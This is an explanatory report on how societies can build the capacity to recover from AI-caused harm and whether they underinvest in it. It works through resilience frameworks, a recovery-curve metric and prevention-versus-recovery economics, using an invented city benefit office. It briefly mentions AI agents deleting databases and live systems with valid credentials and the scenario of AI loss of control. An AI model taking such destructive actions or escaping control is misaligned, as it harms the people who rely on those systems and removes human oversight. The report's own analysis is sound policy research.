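# Recovering from harm caused by AI: how societies can build the capacity, and whether they underinvest in it

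## What recovery from AI-caused harm involves

Recovery from AI-caused harm means restoring services, rights, livelihoods and trust after an AI system, or a person using one, has done damage. A society's recovery capacity is the people, plans, money, spare systems and legal powers it can use to do this. The subject is new, and most of its ideas come from disaster management, computer security and public law. Few AI-caused disasters have been large so far, so most of the evidence comes from cyberattacks, blackouts, automated government decisions and natural disasters, which only partly resemble AI failures.

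Researchers have turned to recovery because they expect safeguards to fail sometimes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) starts from the expectation that frontier AI (the most capable current systems) will cause some incidents and systemic harm despite safeguards, and it lists institutions' ability to recover from disruption as something to improve. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system causes harm or nearly does. Whether societies spend too little on recovering from such events is open to debate. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review guided by over 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) give one reason to suspect that they do: the benefits of resilience spread so widely that individual companies and agencies tend to underinvest in it.

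### The basic terms

An invented example can illustrate the definitions. A city pays income and housing support to 50,000 households, about 2,000 payments a day. An AI system reads the claims, decides who qualifies, sets the amounts and sends the payment file to the bank. One morning, after a software update, it begins to reject valid claims and miscalculate others, and it records its errors in the claimants' files. Only 40% of that day's payments go out correctly.

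Prevention makes such an event less likely. The city could have run the update on last month's claims and compared the results before using it on live payments. Response, in the first hours and days, stops the event from spreading and protects people. Officials switch the system off, ask the bank to hold the faulty file and hand out emergency cash to families who have no money. Recovery then restores services, rights, livelihoods and trust. The city pays the arrears, rebuilds the records, reverses the wrongful rejections and compensates a tenant who lost her flat.

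Adaptation means changing how a service is set up so that the next failure does less damage. The city might keep a dozen caseworkers practised at assessing claims, or rewrite its contract so that the supplier cannot push updates unannounced. The caseworkers would give it a fallback, which is a way to deliver the service by hand or with simpler technology when the AI system is out of use. Recovery is one part of resilience, the wider ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. An AI emergency is an incident that exceeds the ordinary capacity of the organisations affected and calls for government coordination, as would happen if the same supplier's update broke the payment systems of forty cities at once.

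In disaster planning, the Resilience Committee of the Structural Engineers Association of California (SEAOC) distinguishes preparedness from response and recovery, defining it as activities undertaken in advance to develop the capacity to respond and recover. Recovery happens after the event, but a city has to build most of the capacity for it beforehand, for example by training caseworkers.

Response and recovery are harder to separate for software than for an earthquake. Switching off the benefit system stops it from making new errors, but if the housing office and the tax authority have already copied the corrupted records, their own systems keep making wrong decisions based on them, and people continue to be harmed.

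### Two frameworks, and where recovery sits in each

Bengio and colleagues sort resilience measures into four functions, based on what the measures do before, during and after a shock. The table lists each function with the examples they give for cyberattacks that use AI and the counterparts in the city's benefit office.

| Function | Purpose | Examples for AI-enabled cyberattacks | Counterpart in the benefit office |
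|---|---|---|---|
| Resist | Reduce the likelihood or severity of a shock before it occurs | Multi-factor authentication; regular vulnerability assessments | Trial run of the update on old claims |
| Absorb | Maintain critical functions during the shock | Isolating infected systems while backup infrastructure keeps critical operations going | Paying every household last month's amount |
| Recover | Help restore normal function afterwards | Rebuilding systems from offline backups without paying a ransom | Arrears, corrected records, reversed decisions |
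| Adapt | Transform systems to reduce vulnerability to future shocks | Incentives for security measures; incident reporting to qualified bodies | Caseworkers kept in practice; new contract terms |

The recovery entry for biological and chemical attacks is a strategic stockpile of vaccines, antibiotics and equipment. For deceptive synthetic media, it is a procedure for telling customers, the press and the public that the material was fake, and for AI risks in general, it is a set of incident response protocols. These entries mostly concern getting systems running again. None of them covers people wronged by an automated decision, and insurance, which pays for losses, is listed under "adapt" because it changes who bears risk. A stockpile for rapid use in an outbreak would count as response in the vocabulary above. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that one measure can serve several overlapping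 functions. Their examples come from precedents that did not involve AI, and they report little concrete evidence on how well such measures work when AI is involved.

The other framework, from *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), divides the causal chain leading to harm into five steps: someone develops an AI capability, it spreads to users, somebody uses it in a way that could cause harm, an initial harm occurs, and that harm leads to further impact, such as deaths or economic loss. Measures aimed at the first two steps change which capabilities exist and who has them. Measures aimed at the later steps count as adaptation, which takes three forms. Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or more costly. Defence reduces the chance that the harmful use succeeds once it occurs. Remedy reduces the further impact once the initial harm has occurred.

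In the framework that Bernardi and colleagues propose, recovery is a form of remedy. If synthetic media have manipulated an election, they suggest transparent investigations and, in extreme cases with robust evidence, a rerun. For a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, they list compensation schemes, redundant systems and plans for rapid repair. Where institutions have handed important decisions to AI systems that decide badly, they suggest that government agencies could remove those systems from that role, much as antitrust agencies act against harmful corporate conduct. They offer these examples to illustrate the framework and make no claim about their merits.

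Remedy is wider than recovery because it includes redundant infrastructure, such as a hospital's backup generator, which absorbs a shock but repairs nothing. What counts as remedy also depends on where the analyst places the initial harm. In the benefit office, a clerk who catches the system's rejection of a valid claim before payday is providing a remedy if the initial harm is the rejection, but is part of the defence if it is the missed payment. Bernardi and colleagues allow for this ambiguity, particularly in accidents, where there is no attacker's plan to define what counts as the first success. Anyone who uses the framework to divide a budget has to fix the initial harm beforehand, or the clerk's salary could be counted as spending on either defence or remedy.

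The four functions suit an operator working out what has to be ready at each stage of an outage, while the causal chain suits a policymaker deciding where to intervene. The causal chain also keeps attention on the consequences for people after the technical fault is gone.

### The recovery curve

Earthquake engineers have a simple way to measure what a disruption costs. Michel Bruneau and co-authors proposed it in 2003, in *A Framework to Quantitatively Assess and Enhance the Seismic Resilience of Communities*. Plot the quality of a service over time, with 100% as normal. When the shock comes the line drops, and as repairs proceed it climbs back. The loss is the area between the normal level and the actual one:

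L = ∫ (100 − Q(t)) dt, from t₀ to t₁

Q(t) is the percentage of normal service at time t, t₀ is when the shock hits, and t₁ is when service returns to normal. If service recovers at a constant rate, the area between Q(t) and 100% is a triangle, which engineers call the "resilience triangle".

Service at the benefit office falls to 40% and recovers steadily over 10 days. The triangle is 60 points high and 10 days long, so the loss is ½ × 60 × 10 = 300 percentage-point days, equal to three full days without payments. At 2,000 payments a day, the city fails to make 6,000 payments on time.

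The triangle shrinks if service drops less at the start or if repair is faster. If a fallback holds service at 70% on the first day and repair lifts it steadily to 100% over the same 10 days, the loss is ½ × 30 × 10 = 150. If there is no fallback but repair takes 5 days, the loss is ½ × 60 × 5 = 150. Each change halves the loss, and together they cut it to 75. Bruneau and co-authors used "robustness" for limiting the initial drop and "rapidity" for repairing quickly. They treated redundancy (spare components) and resourcefulness (the ability to mobilise people and money) as the means to both.

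The halving depends on the shape of the recovery line. If the fallback only provides a floor of 70%, and the repaired system adds nothing until it passes that level on the fifth day, the loss is 225 percentage-point days, a reduction of a quarter. Software also tends to come back in one step. If nothing improves until a corrected system goes live on the tenth day, the loss is 600 without the fallback and 300 with it. A planner who compares a fallback with faster repair therefore needs to estimate how service will return as well as when.

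The curve also ignores differences in need, giving a late payment to a household with savings the same weight as one to a household about to be evicted. It measures the flow of service but not the backlog. On the tenth day the city is back at 100%, but 6,000 households are still waiting for money. If staff can handle 10% more than the normal daily load, they clear 200 old payments a day and need another 30 days to finish, three times the length of the disruption. Somebody also has to choose what Q measures. The National Academies' *National Earthquake Resilience* (2011) noted that disaster research had neither a consensus definition of resilience nor a standard metric for it, although that field has far more experience of damage than AI policy does.

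### What has to be recovered

It helps to sort AI-caused harms by what has to be recovered, because a single failure can damage several things at once, and they mend in different ways and at different speeds.

Restoring a service is the most familiar case of recovery and the one the recovery curve fits best. The benefit office needs a working way to pay people, with or without AI. Many organisations may lack one. TechRadar's *How to build enterprise resilience in the face of growing AI risk*, an opinion article by an executive at a risk-management company, warns that firms whose AI-enabled workflows fail may have no manual fallback and may not know which parts of the business are affected. It also cites an analysis of nearly 178,000 public technology incidents, in which AI-related ones made up more than a tenth of reported outages, roughly six times the 2023 rate. The executive's company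 has an interest in the subject, and "AI-related" covers both AI products that went down and AI systems that damaged something else, so the figure is better evidence of growing dependence on AI than of growing harm.

Recovering data is a different problem. According to the same article, AI agents (systems that take actions on their own) have deleted data, databases and live systems while using valid credentials, so ordinary monitoring detected nothing until the damage was done. Recovery then means restoring a trusted state, a version of the systems and records that someone has checked and found free of corruption. If the benefit system had been writing small errors for three weeks before anyone noticed, the nightly backups from those weeks would contain them too. The city would have to restore an older backup and re-enter three weeks of genuine changes by hand.

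Even after the system is restarted, someone with legal authority has to reopen each wrongly rejected claim, pay what was due and compensate the claimant for losses caused by the delay, such as a late fee, a high-interest loan or a lost tenancy. Each claim has to be reviewed separately because the facts and consequences differ. This work can continue long after the service looks normal, and a city that tracks only its payment rate will not see it.

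People can lose income when an AI failure, or the spread of AI itself, puts them out of work or takes trade away from their business. Bengio and colleagues apply their four functions to the labour market, classing unemployment insurance as an absorbing measure and reskilling and redevelopment programmes as recovery measures. Bernardi and colleagues observe that compensation could in principle exceed what a displaced worker used to earn, leaving that person better off, "at least financially". The loss of the occupation itself is harder to make up for with money.

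Public trust cannot be restored from a backup as data can. After the benefit failure, some residents will stop applying for money they are owed, and others will dispute correct decisions. Bernardi and colleagues expect impartial and transparent investigations to help after a manipulated election, because they can prevent secondary harm that a disgruntled public might cause. The same reasoning applies to a benefit office, but Bernardi and colleagues do not measure how much trust an investigation restores.

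Finally, recovery may involve regaining control over the AI itself. In the city, this depends on whether staff have the access rights, the contractual right and the knowledge to overrule the system or turn it off. The extreme case is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. Even a successful shutdown might do damage. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) treats resilience to the harm from restricting or closing critical infrastructure as a separate need for society.

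Different people are usually responsible for each of these classes. Engineers restore the service, database administrators the records, caseworkers and courts the rights, and a treasury the income. If an official declares the incident over when the first of these groups has finished, only one of the six classes has been dealt with.

### Why recovery need not mean going back

Disaster planners define recovery more broadly than everyday usage, which suggests a return to the way things were. The SEAOC committee describes recovery as restoring a community to its pre-event state "or better" within a reasonable time, and the National Academies held that it should also reduce future risk.

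With AI, there are strong reasons to want something other than the old state. Before the failure, the benefit system already accepted unannounced updates and had no fallback, so restoring it exactly would restore the cause of the failure. It may also have been treating some claimants unfairly for months without anyone noticing, and those people would gain nothing from a return to normal. Sometimes the old state cannot be restored, because the caseworkers who once did the job have left and the supplier no longer supports the earlier model. The city may also no longer want AI to decide claims once it has seen the damage.

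Academic work on resilience has allowed for this from early on. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to ecology, where it described whether a system could absorb change and keep the relationships between its parts despite constant surprises. Social scientists then applied it to communities that cope with a disruption, adapt based on experience and transform their institutions. In both fields, the aim is for something worth keeping to survive, which may be a function rather than a form. For the city, that function is paying eligible households the right amount on the right day.

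Redesigning a failed system to make it better than before takes longer than repairing it, and each extra day adds to the total loss of service. Families without money cannot wait for a procurement review. A city can ease this conflict by first restoring payments in a simple form, such as last month's amount for everyone, and rebuilding the system afterwards. It also needs to say in advance what level of service and redress counts as recovery, and by when, so that people can hold it to its promise.

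### The dispute over "AI resilience"

The term "AI resilience" spread during 2026 without a settled meaning. *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026) gathered views from more than 50 experts, who could not entirely agree. Backup teams took the term to mean restoring a system after an AI agent had corrupted or deleted something, security teams to mean treating agents as a new kind of identity, and governance teams to mean proof for regulators.

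Policy researchers do not agree on what resilience means either. RAND (2026), in *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience*, urges policymakers to make resilience the main aim of their AI policy. It uses the word to mean a society's ability to take a shock, adjust to it and recover. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, makes resilience a core element of a competitive national strategy. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, apply it to American critical infrastructure that runs on AI, where they see adoption growing faster than the ability to guard against the risks. Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi (2025), in *Human Resilience in the AI Era*, use the word in a more psychological sense. For them, a resilient person stays goal-directed under stress, a resilient group can offer trusted support and correction, and a resilient organisation learns and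 recovers from the problems it detects.

Part of the disagreement is over whether resilience includes prevention. Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as the capacity to adapt, and they take as given which AI capabilities exist and how they spread, so making a model safer doesn't count. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit connected with the company OpenAI, does count it. In June 2026 Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, described AI resilience as the whole "ecosystem approach" needed to mitigate AI's risks, with model safety as one of four initial areas alongside biological threats, cybersecurity and the effects on young people. His historical precedents are fire safety (fire-resistant materials, hydrants, fire departments, building codes) and electrical safety (insulation, breakers, testing bodies, standards). Almost all of these measures prevent harm or limit it as it happens,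 and none rebuilds homes after a fire or supports the people who lived in them. Bengio and colleagues are inconsistent on prevention, since their chapter defines resilience as the ability to resist, absorb, recover and adapt, while their glossary leaves out "resist".

Critics object to the term's breadth for different reasons. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #161 Part 2*, accuses the OpenAI Foundation of directing its money mostly to generic good causes labeled "AI", and of using language that avoids naming the risk that AI kills everyone. Simons and colleagues warn that the term could be an empty buzzword. They note that technology companies have used it in promotional material and in arguments against regulation. They also record the objection that it presents the technology as inevitable and passes responsibility to people downstream, who must then adjust.

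That objection bears on whether resilience should accompany controls on AI or replace them. Bernardi and colleagues call it a complement. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, advocating resilience as the overarching approach to catastrophic risks. In a later essay from the institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they contrast it with nonproliferation, the policy of keeping dangerous capabilities in few hands, which they consider brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner likewise expects a serious nonproliferation regime to be ineffective and to damage freedom. She prefers an approach focused on resilience, though she does not claim it is perfect. The Federation of American Scientists includes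 resilience as one of several pillars in *Converging Risks*, but cautions that it "should not excuse preventable upstream risks".

Narayanan and Kapoor's point about chokepoints is a good argument for having many defences. It is a much weaker argument for investing in recovery, since a society could distribute its defences widely and still have no plan for the people they fail to protect. This is easy to overlook because "resilience" covers so much. Money labelled "AI resilience" can go to pathogen detection, software patching or tests of new models, all of which may be worth having, and still leave a city with nobody who can assess a claim by hand.

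## Weighing recovery against prevention

A city that uses an AI system to assess claims could spend money each year on caseworkers who can assess them by hand if the system fails, or spend the same money on testing it better. Economists have a standard way to compare these options. In *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (1972), Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker called spending that makes a loss less likely, such as on a burglar alarm, "self-protection", and spending that makes a loss smaller "self-insurance". Prevention corresponds to self-protection. Recovery is a kind of self-insurance because faster repair and prompt compensation reduce the total damage. Self-insurance also includes equipment that limits damage as it happens, such as sprinklers.

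### The expected-loss model

Let p be the chance of a harmful event in a given year and L the damage it does. Spending x on prevention lowers p, and spending y on recovery lowers L. The expected annual loss is

E = p(x) · L(y)

One more dollar of prevention reduces the expected loss by −p′(x) · L(y), where p′(x) is the change in probability per extra dollar (a negative number). One more dollar of recovery reduces it by −L′(y) · p(x). If either amount is larger, a planner with a fixed budget gains by moving a dollar towards it. At the best division the two are therefore equal:

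−p′(x) · L(y) = −L′(y) · p(x)

Dividing both sides by p(x) · L(y) gives a simpler rule:

−p′(x) / p(x) = −L′(y) / L(y)

The next dollar should go wherever it brings the larger percentage cut, whether in the probability of the event or in the damage it does. If another million dollars would lower the probability by 10% when spent on prevention, or the damage by 15% when spent on recovery, it should go to recovery, whether the event is common or rare. The event's probability does affect how large the total budget should be, since more spending is worthwhile only while the next dollar saves at least a dollar.

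Suppose the benefit office's AI system has a 4% chance each year of a failure that does $100 million of damage. A testing programme would halve the chance. A recovery programme, with practised caseworkers, clean backups and a compensation process ready to start, would cut the damage by 40%.

| Programme | Chance per year | Damage ($ million) | Expected annual loss ($ million) | Saving ($ million) |
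|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4% | 100 | 4.0 | – |
| Testing only | 2% | 100 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Recovery only | 4% | 60 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Both | 2% | 60 | 1.2 | 2.8 |

The savings from each programme alone add up to $3.6 million a year, but the two together save only $2.8 million, because testing halves the number of failures the recovery programme has to repair. If the recovery programme costs $1 million a year, it is worth funding on its own, since it saves $1.6 million. Once the testing programme is running, the recovery programme saves only another $0.8 million, which is less than it costs.

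Economists call two goods substitutes when more of one lowers the value of an extra unit of the other. In this model, prevention and recovery are always substitutes, because an extra dollar spent on recovery is worth −L′(y) · p(x), and prevention lowers p. Anyone who calls them complements must therefore be using the word in another sense or rejecting part of the model.

### Two senses of "complement"

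In economics, two goods are complements when having more of one makes an extra unit of the other more valuable, as with printers and ink. In everyday speech, a complement covers what something else leaves out. Bernardi and colleagues call adaptation "complementary" in the everyday sense. They argue that controlling which AI capabilities exist and how they spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such control blocks beneficial uses along with harmful ones. Recovery can complement prevention in this sense, and so belong in almost every sensible budget, even though each dollar spent on prevention makes recovery slightly less valuable.

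The simplest reason to fund both is diminishing returns. Suppose a first round of testing halves the city's risk to 2%, and a harder second round would cut it only to 1.5%. The second round would save $0.5 million a year, while the recovery programme would save $0.8 million, so the city should choose recovery if they cost the same. This argument requires each round of testing to remove a smaller percentage of the remaining risk. If every round halved the risk, the savings would still shrink from $2 million to $1 million to $0.5 million, but testing would beat recovery each time because it would cut the remaining expected loss by 50%, compared with 40% for recovery.

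Some evidence suggests that preventing AI harm is getting harder. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models what happens after a leading developer demonstrates a dangerous capability. Better hardware, more efficient algorithms and spreading knowledge make the capability cheaper to reproduce, so more actors have a reason to acquire it, and access restrictions have to hold back a growing number of them. The model is stylised and concerns deliberate acquisition, so it has little bearing on accidents like the city's. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026), 24 American experts rated 11 categories of measures meant to make AI catastrophes less likely. After three rounds in early 2025, they expressed only "limited optimism". Such opinions can suggest that prevention is difficult, but they don't show how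 much risk another dollar spent on it would remove.

The first steps in building recovery capacity may also still be inexpensive. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that these policies concentrate on capability evaluations, deployment gates and limits on use, and neglect the institutions that would coordinate a response when those measures fail. It proposes that developers and others exchange their if-then plans in advance, including how they would turn a warning sign into a decision. This proposal concerns response more than recovery, and neglect alone doesn't prove that spending would be good value, but it does make it more likely that some inexpensive steps haven't been taken.

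Aversion to very large losses is another reason to spend on recovery. A government may reasonably regard one $100 million disaster as worse than a hundred $1 million ones. One way to represent this is to square the damage before multiplying by its probability. The city's score is then 4% of 100 squared, or 400. Testing lowers it by 200 and recovery by 256, so recovery moves ahead, because testing makes the worst case rarer but no smaller. Georges Dionne and Louis Eeckhoudt found a similar asymmetry in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Increased Risk Aversion* (1985). In their model, a more risk-averse person always buys more self-insurance, which reduces the size of a loss, but may buy more or less self-protection, which reduces its probability.

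Even so, the two programmes are substitutes, because together they lower the score by 328, less than the 456 their separate effects add up to. Recovery's advantage also depends on recovery working in the worst case. A team that can repair one city's payment system may be overwhelmed when forty fail together, and only prevention helps with an outcome that cannot be reversed.

### When the safeguards fail together

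Errors that all the preventive measures share make further prevention less effective. If three checks on a software update each miss one dangerous fault in five, and they fail independently, all three miss the same fault 0.8% of the time. A fourth check would lower that to 0.16%, a cut of 80%. But suppose there is also a 2% chance that one mistake makes every check miss the fault, perhaps because they all use the same old claims, which don't include the kind of household the update mishandles. Three checks then miss about 2.8% of faults and four miss about 2.2%. The fourth check now removes little more than a fifth of the risk, so a recovery programme that cuts the damage by 40% for the same price is the better purchase.

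Preventive measures can cause damage too. In 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update to software that protects Windows computers. The affected machines crashed and could not restart until staff repaired them by hand. Jackson cites estimates of more than $5 billion in losses for American firms and about $13 billion worldwide. This was an ordinary software failure, but AI monitoring tools installed across many organisations could fail in the same way. Jackson also cites the sociologist Charles Perrow's warning that an alarm added after an accident might only create new ways for components to interact.

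The same error can also make recovery fail. If the city's emergency payments run through the same supplier's software, or its backups contain the same corrupted records, the damage stays at $100 million however much the city has spent on recovery. A recovery programme can reduce the damage by 40% only if it is independent of whatever failed.

Prevention and recovery are complements in the economist's sense in one situation, when having a fallback makes it worthwhile to act on a warning. Suppose a monitoring tool raises alarms about the benefit system, and one alarm in twenty is correct. Ignoring a correct alarm leads to $100 million of damage, so ignoring any alarm has an expected cost of $5 million. If switching the system off stops payments and costs $10 million, officials who weigh the two costs will leave it running, and the alarm is useless to them. If caseworkers can take over, switching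 off costs perhaps $1 million, and each alarm is worth $4 million. In the model, p then depends on y as well as x, which the product p(x)L(y) leaves out.

Prevention can also make recovery more valuable. If an AI agent can alter only certain records, any corruption may stay small enough for staff to find and reverse. These cases are better evidence than diminishing returns that prevention and recovery complement each other, but they apply only to particular pairs of measures. A compensation fund, for example, does not make an alarm more useful.

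### Acting without knowing the odds

Advocates of resilience often point out that nobody knows how likely the main AI risks are. That uncertainty alone does not change the decision of a risk-neutral planner, who wants the lowest average loss. Suppose half the city's advisers put the chance of failure at 1% and half at 7%, and the planner gives both groups equal weight. Testing saves either $0.5 million or $3.5 million, an average of $2 million, and recovery saves either $0.4 million or $2.8 million, an average of $1.6 million. Both averages equal the savings at a known 4% chance of failure. A cautious planner who budgeted for 7% would spend more in total but would still rank testing first.

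Other kinds of uncertainty do matter. The planner may not know which event will happen, whether a safeguard works, or how much they can learn by waiting. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026) wrote the guide *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* with the support of Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. It distinguishes risk, where someone can estimate the likelihood and severity of an event, from uncertainty, where nobody can reliably estimate one or both. For instance, policymakers may know that AI helps with certain cyber tasks without knowing how much more frequent or severe attacks on an economy will become.

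The Mila guide proposes that governments stop relying solely on predicted probabilities and impacts. They could also reduce vulnerabilities, limit how far harm spreads and keep the capacity to adapt as knowledge improves. Waiting for conclusive evidence has a downside, because AI adoption continues in the meantime. Régis and her co-authors cite OECD figures showing that the share of firms using AI rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025.

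This advice is sound for measures that would be useful in many possible events, or that a government can easily change later. It helps less with dividing a budget. Reducing vulnerabilities and limiting the spread of harm both include a good deal of prevention and response, and a city still has to estimate roughly what each measure would achieve.

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the classic argument for preparing for unforeseen harms. His *Searching for Safety* (1988) contrasts anticipation, which tries to predict and prevent dangers, with resilience, the capacity to cope with unexpected dangers once they appear and to learn from them. He thought anticipation suited predictable, well-understood dangers. For others he preferred resilience, because many feared dangers never arrive and the money spent on preventing them can't be spent on the ones that do. Wealth, knowledge and flexible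 organisations, by contrast, help with almost any emergency.

To estimate what this flexibility is worth, suppose the city's 4% annual risk comes from ten different failures, each with a 0.4% chance of happening and causing $100 million of damage. The chance of two in one year is small enough to ignore. If planners have thought of only three of the failures, testing that halves the chance of each of those three saves an average of $0.6 million a year. A recovery programme that works against all ten saves $1.6 million.

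Recovery measures often work against only some harms. Backups restore records but don't help a tenant who has lost her flat, and a vaccine stockpile works only against the diseases it covers. Some preventive measures, such as releasing an update to a few offices before the rest, catch faults that nobody predicted. The important difference is between measures that work against many harms and those that work against few, and both prevention and recovery include some of each.

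Wildavsky also favoured learning by trial and error over demanding proof of safety before any trial. This approach requires errors to be small, visible and survivable. If forty cities install the same update on the same day, none of them can learn from a smaller trial first. The people harmed by an error may also not be the ones who benefit from the lesson, as when a household loses its income and the supplier learns how to improve its product.

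### Resilience as a strategy for AI

In RAND's *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience*, Ramzanali and Sitaraman argue for making resilience the central goal of AI policy, mainly by contrasting it with inaction. They say that governments did nothing about social media and have so far waited to see what AI does, and that neither approach made society better able to cope. This is a good argument against waiting, since it takes time to train caseworkers and set up clean backups. But it doesn't settle how much of the money should go to recovery rather than prevention, because a government could also stop waiting by testing every system thoroughly.

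In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments that fail to invest in resilience will eventually have to take extraordinary measures that are more onerous and less effective, such as restricting who may have AI capabilities. On this view, resilience is meant to replace some kinds of prevention. If they are right, a comparison of recovery and prevention should also count the drawbacks of heavy restrictions, including the useful products that people would lose.

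Jackson's case for resilience starts with Perrow's argument that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and are so tightly coupled that failures spread before anyone can intervene. Jackson expects AI agents to produce "normal AI accidents" because they act quickly inside systems that are already complex. He draws on an earlier report with David Frelinger that used cyber incidents, industrial accidents and natural disasters as analogies, and described possible AI incidents costing from millions of dollars to billions or more. Each would fall well short of a national catastrophe, but enough of them could cancel out the technology's benefits.

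Jackson describes four possible futures. In the mildest, incidents are mostly small and local, and the benefits of AI far exceed its costs. In the second, costs almost match benefits. In the third, failures regularly spread between organisations, and costs slightly exceed benefits. In the last, costs greatly exceed benefits, but humans do not go extinct. He gives no dollar values for these futures. His only figure comes from an illustration of the two middle cases, where he assumes that a country that adopts advanced AI later than the leader, but handles accidents better, bears costs 5% lower.

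An invented example shows how much this 5% can matter. Suppose AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year, and accidents cost the leader 95 a year and the follower 90.25. The leader then gains 5 a year and the follower 9.75. If the leader starts five years earlier, the follower's accumulated gains overtake the leader's a little over ten years after the leader began. If accidents instead cost the leader 103 a year, they cost the follower 97.85, so the leader loses 3 a year while the follower gains 2.15.

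The result depends on accident costs being close to benefits. If accidents cost the leader only 20 a year, it gains 80 and the follower gains 81, and the follower needs about 400 years to catch up. The illustration also leaves out the cost of the measures that produce the saving. Jackson's list of measures includes manual fallbacks and continuity plans, which help with recovery, but also limits on what agents may do and switches to stop them, which belong to prevention and response. His scenarios therefore support spending on AI risk in general when accidents are frequent and costly, but they don't show that recovery is a better use of the money than prevention. Jackson states that his focus on living with accidents is not an argument against prevention.

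He does identify one practical advantage of recovery, which is that most resilience measures work before anyone knows whether a criminal, a foreign state or an AI agent caused the damage. A city can pay emergency cash to households on the first day, while investigators may need months to find out who was responsible.

### Whether recovery encourages risk

People tend to take more risk when someone else bears part of the loss, which economists call moral hazard. One objection to building the capacity to recover from AI harm is that developers may release riskier systems if they know society can cope with the consequences, and that governments may relax their rules for the same reason.

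The objection can be serious even in the simple model. Suppose the supplier of the benefit system decides whether to run the testing programme, which costs it $0.4 million a year. The supplier bears a quarter of any damage, or $25 million, through penalties and lost business. Halving the 4% risk saves it an expected $0.5 million a year, so it runs the tests. The city then introduces its recovery programme, which cuts the damage to $60 million and the supplier's share to $15 million. Testing now saves the supplier only $0.3 million a year, so it stops. The expected annual loss is now $2.4 million, up from $2 million before the city introduced the programme. The $0.4 million the supplier saves by not testing only offsets this increase, so the city's spending on recovery has produced no overall benefit.

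Whether the supplier keeps testing depends on how much of the damage it bears. If it bore 40%, testing would still be worth $0.48 million to it after the recovery programme began, so it would continue. The city could also base the penalty on the harm that would have occurred without the public recovery effort, so that the supplier would still face $25 million. Ehrlich and Becker made a related point that insurance can encourage prevention instead of discouraging it when the premium falls as the buyer takes more care.

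Evidence from other fields is mixed on whether protection makes people less careful. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), Sam Peltzman argued that compulsory safety equipment led American drivers to drive less carefully, and that the resulting deaths offset the lives it saved. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003) found that seat belts reduced deaths, with no significant sign of more careless driving. *Moral Hazard in Natural Disaster Insurance Markets* (2017), by Paul Hudson and co-authors, found no moral hazard among insured households facing floods in Germany and hurricanes in the United States.

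The evidence from banking is more worrying. *Does Deposit Insurance Increase Banking System Stability?* (2002), by Aslı Demirgüç-Kunt and Enrica Detragiache, examined 61 countries between 1980 and 1997 and found that explicit deposit insurance tended to make banking crises more likely, especially where institutions were weak. One plausible explanation for the difference is that an insured driver can still die in a crash and an insured household still loses its home for months after a flood, whereas a bank's owners can keep the profits of a risky loan and leave much of the loss to the insurer. An AI developer whose failures mainly harm strangers seems closer to the bank's owners than to the driver or the household.

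The effect on developers' caution also depends on who receives the help. A government that promises to cover a developer's liabilities directly reduces the developer's reason to be careful. A city that trains caseworkers helps claimants, which is unlikely to have much influence on a company's decision to release a new model. Refusing to help claimants in order to keep developers careful would burden the people already harmed.

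Prevention can also create moral hazard. An office that trusts a certified system may let its staff's manual skills lapse, so a rare failure does more damage. On balance, the moral hazard objection is a strong reason to make developers pay for the harm they cause and to keep safety rules in force when recovery improves, but a much weaker reason to leave society unprepared.

### What disaster-mitigation ratios measure

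Advocates of preparedness often cite the high returns on preparing for natural disasters. The best-known American figures come from *Natural Hazard Mitigation Saves* (2019), by the National Institute of Building Sciences, a non-profit. It estimated that federal mitigation grants save $6 for every $1 spent, and that adopting up-to-date building codes saves $11. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness reduces future damage by about $15, although voters reward such spending far less than relief.

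A benefit-cost ratio of this kind divides the losses a measure should avoid over its lifetime by its cost. The building institute's estimates include property damage, interrupted business, deaths and injuries, among other losses, and give less weight to losses further in the future. The measures include raising or buying out houses on flood plains and strengthening buildings against wind and earthquakes. Nearly all of them reduce the damage done when a hazard strikes. In this report's terms, they help a community resist a shock, so the ratios provide little evidence about the return on repair crews, compensation or income support afterwards.

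The ratios are also averages over whole programmes, so the next project may return much less than those already built. American grant rules generally require a project to pass a cost-benefit test before it receives money, which raises the average. Healy and Malhotra's ratio comes from a statistical comparison of American counties, so it depends on how well the comparison accounts for other differences between them.

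The annual risk, p, is harder to estimate for AI than for floods. Engineers can estimate how often a river floods from decades of measurements, but AI systems change within months and attackers adapt to defences. Recovery measures may also become outdated sooner. Raising a house protects it for decades, while a plan for restoring an AI service may be out of date after the supplier's next model. The same recovery programme can look worthwhile or wasteful depending on p. If it costs $1 million a year and cuts the damage by $40 million, its benefit-cost ratio is 1.6 at a 4% annual risk but only 0.16 at 0.4%.

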